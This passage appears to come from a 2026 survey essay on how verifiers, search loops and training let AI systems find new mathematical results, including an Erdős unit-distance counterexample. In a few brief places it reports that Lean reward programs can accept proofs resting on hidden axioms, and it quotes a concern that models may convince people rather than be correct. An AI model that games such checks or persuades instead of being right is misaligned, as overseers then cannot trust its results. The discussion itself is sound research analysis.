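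Of five features that might explain the new results, only checking without a stored answer comes close to being necessary. Exact checks, low compute per check and gradual scores all helped, but each was absent in at least one case where a system found a new result. Readable output did little to help systems find results, but it greatly affected what people could do with them afterwards.

### Stored answers

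An answer-matching verifier can only confirm results that somebody already has. Formal statements can cause a milder version of this problem, since a Lean theorem normally states one side of an open question. AlphaProof Nexus avoids this because, as Moalla and colleagues explain, its input files can leave a value in the statement for the system to fill in, such as whether the conjecture is true. For Erdős #125, this meant nobody had to guess in advance that the answer was no.

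This requirement applies only to the verifier that picks out the new result. The general models of 2026 probably trained on many problems with stored answers, and may have learned techniques there that they later used on open problems. Answer-matching rewards may therefore help build a model that makes discoveries, even though they can't reward the discoveries themselves.

However, removing the stored answer doesn't guarantee new results. On most of its problems, AlphaEvolve only matched the best known construction. The Countdown model's range of solutions shrank by about two-thirds, even though its verifier accepted every valid solution.

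### Exactness

A verifier that sometimes accepts wrong candidates becomes more dangerous as the search gets longer. If one candidate in a million solves a problem and the verifier wrongly accepts one in 10,000, a search through a million candidates, about the size of FunSearch's, would produce around 100 false solutions for every real one. Evolution and training make this worse, because they build on whatever the verifier accepts.

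The verifier doesn't have to be exact throughout the search. One exact check at the end is enough for a theorem. AlphaEvolve's matrix programs worked with approximate numbers, and their results were checked exactly only after rounding. The data-centre rule was never checked exactly, but it was still useful.

An exact kernel also gives no protection if the surrounding program doesn't use it properly. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) discusses audits of the programs that reward models for Lean proofs. A program that only compiles the file and scans its text can accept a proof that depends on a hidden axiom, such as the one Lean substitutes for a missing proof. Some accepted proofs failed when auditors rechecked them at the kernel level.

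Human readers make mistakes too, but they were reliable enough to check the short unit-distance proof. The Riemann proof is 17 million lines long, too long for people to check reliably, so confidence in the argument depends almost entirely on the kernel and the other checkers.

### The cost of a check

Fast checks and strong models can substitute for each other to some extent. FunSearch needed about a million programs. At up to 30 seconds each, checking them takes at most 8,300 processor-hours. If each check had taken 100 hours, as it can in AlphaEvolve, the same search would have kept FunSearch's 150 processors busy for 76 years. AlphaEvolve can use such slow checks because its stronger models need only thousands of candidates.

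The unit-distance proof is the extreme case, with very few candidates and the most effort needed to check each one. This worked partly because the proof was short. Victor Wang, one of the nine mathematicians who discuss it in Alon and colleagues, notes that the simplified argument takes a few pages, and that people might have been less willing to check a longer one. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, points out that the success doesn't show how often AI systems have claimed proofs that were wrong. She expects that in many cases it will be easier for a model to convince people than to be right.

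First Proof is a test in which experts grade AI solutions to unpublished research problems. According to Jiang and colleagues, its third round, in October 2026, allowed negative scores for incorrect solutions and gave zero for blank ones, so a system that submits plausible but incorrect solutions can score lower than one that submits nothing.

A search system can need a lot of compute even when each check needs little. *NanoProof* (2026) lists 80,000 TPU-days for AlphaProof's reinforcement learning and another 100,000 for translating its practice problems into Lean. General models have since made much smaller budgets practical. *OEIS Open* (2026) gives an agent Lean, a text editor and some standard mathematical software, with a limit of $50 for each conjecture in its full set.

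### Gradual scores

A score helps most when a solution needs many steps that the model rarely gets right. For example, a solution might need ten independent improvements, each of which the model finds once in a hundred attempts. If the score reflects each improvement, the search needs about 1,000 attempts. If the verifier accepts only the finished solution, the model has to find all ten in the same attempt, which happens once in 10^20 attempts. A stronger model that finds each improvement half the time needs about 20 attempts with a score and 1,024 with a yes/no verdict, which is slower but still practical.

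FunSearch's fairly weak model never completed its target set without building on earlier scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all nine Nexus Erdős problems with only Lean's responses as feedback, while two weaker Gemini models solved none.

Lean's error messages and its checks of unfinished proofs provide more information than a final yes or no, and several systems use them to give partial credit. *ProofEvolve* (2026) explains that formal proofs are hard to evolve because the verdict is binary and a small edit can ruin a promising candidate. It therefore selects unfinished proofs by the subgoals the kernel has accepted, and keeps finished pieces for later proofs. Jiang and colleagues describe a training method that uses Lean to reward each valid step and mark the first failure.

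### Output that people can build on

Lean's kernel accepts AlphaProof's ugly proofs as well as elegant ones, so a result can be new and correct without being readable. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), a paper about tacit knowledge in science, calls such results "verified but rootless". Lean may accept a proof from Nexus that nobody understands.

A readable result can lead to a much better one. Most of FunSearch's gain in the cap set growth rate came after mathematicians read one of its programs. After reading the unit-distance proof, Will Sawin saw that the construction could use the factors of a single prime number instead of several. Alon and colleagues used this idea in their simplified version, and Sawin's *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) then strengthened the bound much further.

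Unexplained output can be useful too, but it takes more work. Egan and colleagues, for example, had to work out the structure of the Hadamard matrices before they could construct more.

### The search loop, the model and the people

None of the ablations removed the verifier, because without it the system could not have chosen between candidates, so the verifier's share of the credit can't be measured. The ablations do allow a comparison between the search loop and the model, but the evidence on the loop is mixed. Evolution was essential in FunSearch, but simple sampling often matched evolution on AlphaEvolve's problems, and independent copies of Gemini solved everything the full Nexus system solved.

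Two engineering studies support the loop. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) tested programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among different services. Each method had ten runs and could request 64 programs per run from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Repeated prompting gained little after the first few programs, while evolution kept improving. *LEMCA* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Nexus also used, to design control systems. The three versions that worked on a single design got stuck at costs 50% to 60% higher than those reached by the two versions that kept a population of designs.

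A strong model therefore doesn't always make a population unnecessary. The difference from Nexus may come from what counts as one attempt. Even in the basic version of Nexus, a copy of the model could revise a proof many times, so a lot of the search happened within a single attempt. In LEMCA, a series of small changes to one design was more likely to end at a design that no small change could improve.

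The unit-distance model had no outside verifier. Arul Shankar, another of the nine authors, writes that its reasoning moved quickly through a wide range of ideas and became methodical once it reached the crucial one. The model apparently judged its own ideas well enough to choose which to pursue. This kind of judgement can fail, as the sign error behind three of OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts shows.

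People contributed most where they designed the evaluator or reformulated the problem, as in the symmetric search for admissible sets and the scoring of near-miss Ramsey graphs. They contributed least to the discovery of the unit-distance proof. Timothy Gowers says no human intervened once the model had been trained and given the problem. People had still posed the problem and made it famous. Daniel Litt observes that the best autonomous results so far have come from running models through whole lists of problems, and mathematicians compiled those lists.

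### The two forms of the narrowing thesis

FunSearch's 512-point cap set, AlphaEvolve's Ramsey graphs, the Nexus proof for Erdős #125 and TTT-Discover's step functions are all new results, and any one of them is enough to refute the strong form of the thesis.

FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and Nexus kept their models frozen, so they don't test the weak form, which is about what a model loses through training.

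AlphaProof, ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover changed the model's weights, but none used the usual recipe of RLVR on a fixed set of questions with stored answers. AlphaProof learned from a tree search, TTT-Discover rewarded the best attempts instead of the average one, and ThetaEvolve used GRPO, but on one open problem at a time. All three show that training can help a model reach particular solutions, but none of the teams measured whether it also made other solutions harder to reach.

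An experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests that the losses come from the training method more than from the training problems. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and another with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written solutions. Both copies were trained on the same mathematics problems. With 256 attempts per question, DAPO lost more questions than it gained on four of six benchmarks, while supervised fine-tuning had no net loss on any. On Minerva, DAPO scored 41% with one attempt and 55% with 256, compared with 36% and 67% for supervised fine-tuning. The comparison is not entirely even, because written solutions can teach the model methods it would not have found by itself.

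The weak form can be true of a model that makes discoveries. The ProRL models in the same study became able to answer some questions but lost the ability to answer a larger number. If one of the newly answered questions had been an open problem, the training would have produced a new result even while narrowing the model.

### Whether a search only recombines what the model contains

A defender of the narrowing thesis can reply that the new results were already implicit in the base model, and that the search and later training added no ideas. On this view, the base model's training data included an enormous amount of mathematics, the search tried combinations of that material, and the verifier picked out one that worked.

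Taken literally, the reply is true but uninformative. Every permitted text has a nonzero probability, so every possible proof is "in" the model, including proofs that nobody will ever find. The reply is testable only if it means that the base model would have found the new result in a realistic number of attempts.

The unit-distance proof is a good test of how much recombination can explain, because experts have traced its parts. Alon and colleagues attribute its main ideas, at least in retrospect, to three earlier lines of work in number theory. Gowers tries to measure what was left for the model to contribute. He imagines giving an expert hints until the expert can finish the proof, and proposes that its difficulty is roughly

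2^k + t

where k is the length of the hints in bits and t is the time that the expert then needs. The term 2^k reflects the option of doing without the hints and trying every possibility. Ten bits of hints correspond to about a thousand possibilities, and fifty bits to about 10^15.

Gowers thinks a few short hints might have brought an expert close to this proof: look for a counterexample, generalise Erdős's grid, and, as Sawin suggested, use number fields of increasing degree while keeping the size of the primes bounded. He guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof on the related distinct distances problem would need much longer hints. He admits that he is speculating, and he expects AI systems to solve problems that will be harder to explain away.

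A hint can be short and still hard to guess. Sawin explains that the natural generalisation, which fixes one number field and uses more and more primes, gives exactly Erdős's old bound whichever field one chooses. That calculation gives no reason to think that changing the field would help. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine authors, had tried to build a counterexample from fields of bounded degree and failed. He had considered letting the degree grow but found the prospect daunting. Wood believes that a suitable group of experts would have found the counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they later spent on the model's proof. But most people believed the conjecture, so there was no particular reason to assemble such a group.

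Recombination is a fair description of this proof, as it is of much good mathematics by people. But a combination that nobody had made is still beyond what was known, so the strong form of the thesis still fails. The description supports a more modest claim, that these systems have so far done best where the necessary ideas already existed and few people had reason to combine them.

Repeated sampling can test whether the base model could have found such a combination without further training, but only weakly. If n independent attempts all fail, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of success per attempt is below about 3/n. The largest number of attempts in the study by Wu and colleagues was 16,384, and even if all of them failed, the chance could still be 1 in 5,500.

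Measuring the probability of one proof doesn't work either. Wu and colleagues found that their base model gave each token of some correct solutions a probability of about 80% on average. At that rate, an exact text of 1,000 tokens has a probability of around 10⁻⁹³, even though each step is likely under the model. One would have to add up the probabilities of all texts that make the same argument.

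A better test would give the base model the proof up to the decisive step (letting the degree of the number fields grow) and count how often it takes that step. Zhou and Li did something similar when they supplied neglected openings in Countdown. If the base model often took the step, it could already produce the idea, and the search or training only had to bring it to that point. If it almost never did but the trained model regularly did, the training had added something important.

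Researchers could also compare the base and trained models on open problems chosen in advance, using the same verifier and the same total computation, including training. To find out how much a result depends on particular sources, they could train a model without one branch of the literature and see whether it still makes the connection. For the most striking proofs, only the companies that own the models could run these tests.

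### Verifiers that can be wrong

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) points out that systems like AlphaEvolve can only work in fields that have an evaluator. Much of science has no exact evaluator. Simulations leave things out, measurements contain noise, and language models that grade other models make mistakes.

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the result determines the next experiment. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the idea to Eve, a robot system King's group built for early drug discovery. King considers it an advantage for science that the physical world does not try to deceive the experimenter.

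A long search can still go wrong when measurements are noisy. Suppose that 10,000 materials are equally good and that random error shifts each measurement by about one unit. The material with the best measurement will appear almost four units better than the average, because the search selects the most favorable error. This apparent advantage grows as more materials are tested. A second measurement of the same material would, on average, show no advantage.

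*ReForge* (2026) shows how such a danger affects a search in practice. The system revises programs that choose the picture quality of streamed video, and tests each revision on recorded network episodes. A revision counts as an improvement only if it gains more than a minimum amount without performance on earlier networks falling below a set floor. In a comparison of methods, a conventional evolutionary search was slightly ahead of a language model after the first stage, by 1.770 to 1.756, but none of its revisions passed the test in the third and fourth stages. Its largest average gain in those stages was 0.007, below the minimum.

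Requiring a minimum gain reduces the risk of accepting a lucky revision, but it also means rejecting small improvements that are real. The language model kept finding passing revisions until the last stage, although its final lead was small. The paper also warns that the evolutionary search can fit the 16 recorded episodes instead of the network itself. The AlphaEvolve team guarded against the same risk by testing its data-centre rule on newer workloads.

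When a language model judges results, the harm from its errors depends on what checks follow. In Nexus, misleading rankings of drafts only wasted computation, because the final check was done in Lean.

Without Lean, people have to do that work. Jiang and colleagues describe a study by Feng and colleagues in which an AI system used ordinary language to screen 700 problems listed as open in Bloom's catalogue, and human experts then evaluated the results. Feng and colleagues counted 13 problems as addressed. Five had solutions that seemed new, and the other eight already had solutions in the literature. The errors that mattered most here were the catalogue's wrong "open" labels, because the label served as a check on novelty.

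### Importance and originality

None of these verifiers tests whether a result is important or original. Lean checks a proof of a trivial theorem the same way it checks a proof of a famous one, and an evaluator gives a rediscovered cap set the same score as a new one of equal size. Beating a published record is good evidence of novelty, as Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue for FunSearch, but someone has to know what the record is.

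Judgements of novelty can also change. Jiang and colleagues summarise a public list of AI work on Erdős problems, with data up to June 2026. The list includes partial and unverified results. For 57 problems, it records a contribution made largely without human help and gives no comparable earlier work. For another 24, someone later found comparable earlier work. Programs can help find such work. PriorProof, for example, tests whether a proof's techniques appear in a dated collection of formal mathematics, but a technique missing from that collection may still be in a paper.

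Wood raises a related question about credit. OpenAI's unit-distance manuscript did not properly cite several closely related ideas in the literature. If a person had written it, readers would assume that the author didn't know the earlier work, but they can't assume this of a language model, which has in some sense read all of it. Mathematicians have not yet agreed on what a paper written by a language model should cite.

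The nine mathematicians judged the importance of the unit-distance result in ways no program could have. Gowers would have recommended it without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. Bloom noted that Erdős had offered $500 for an answer, and he thinks the proof shows that number theory has more to contribute to discrete geometry than people had suspected. He also thinks some geometers will be a little disappointed, because a proof of the conjecture would probably have required powerful new geometric tools, which the counterexample did not need.
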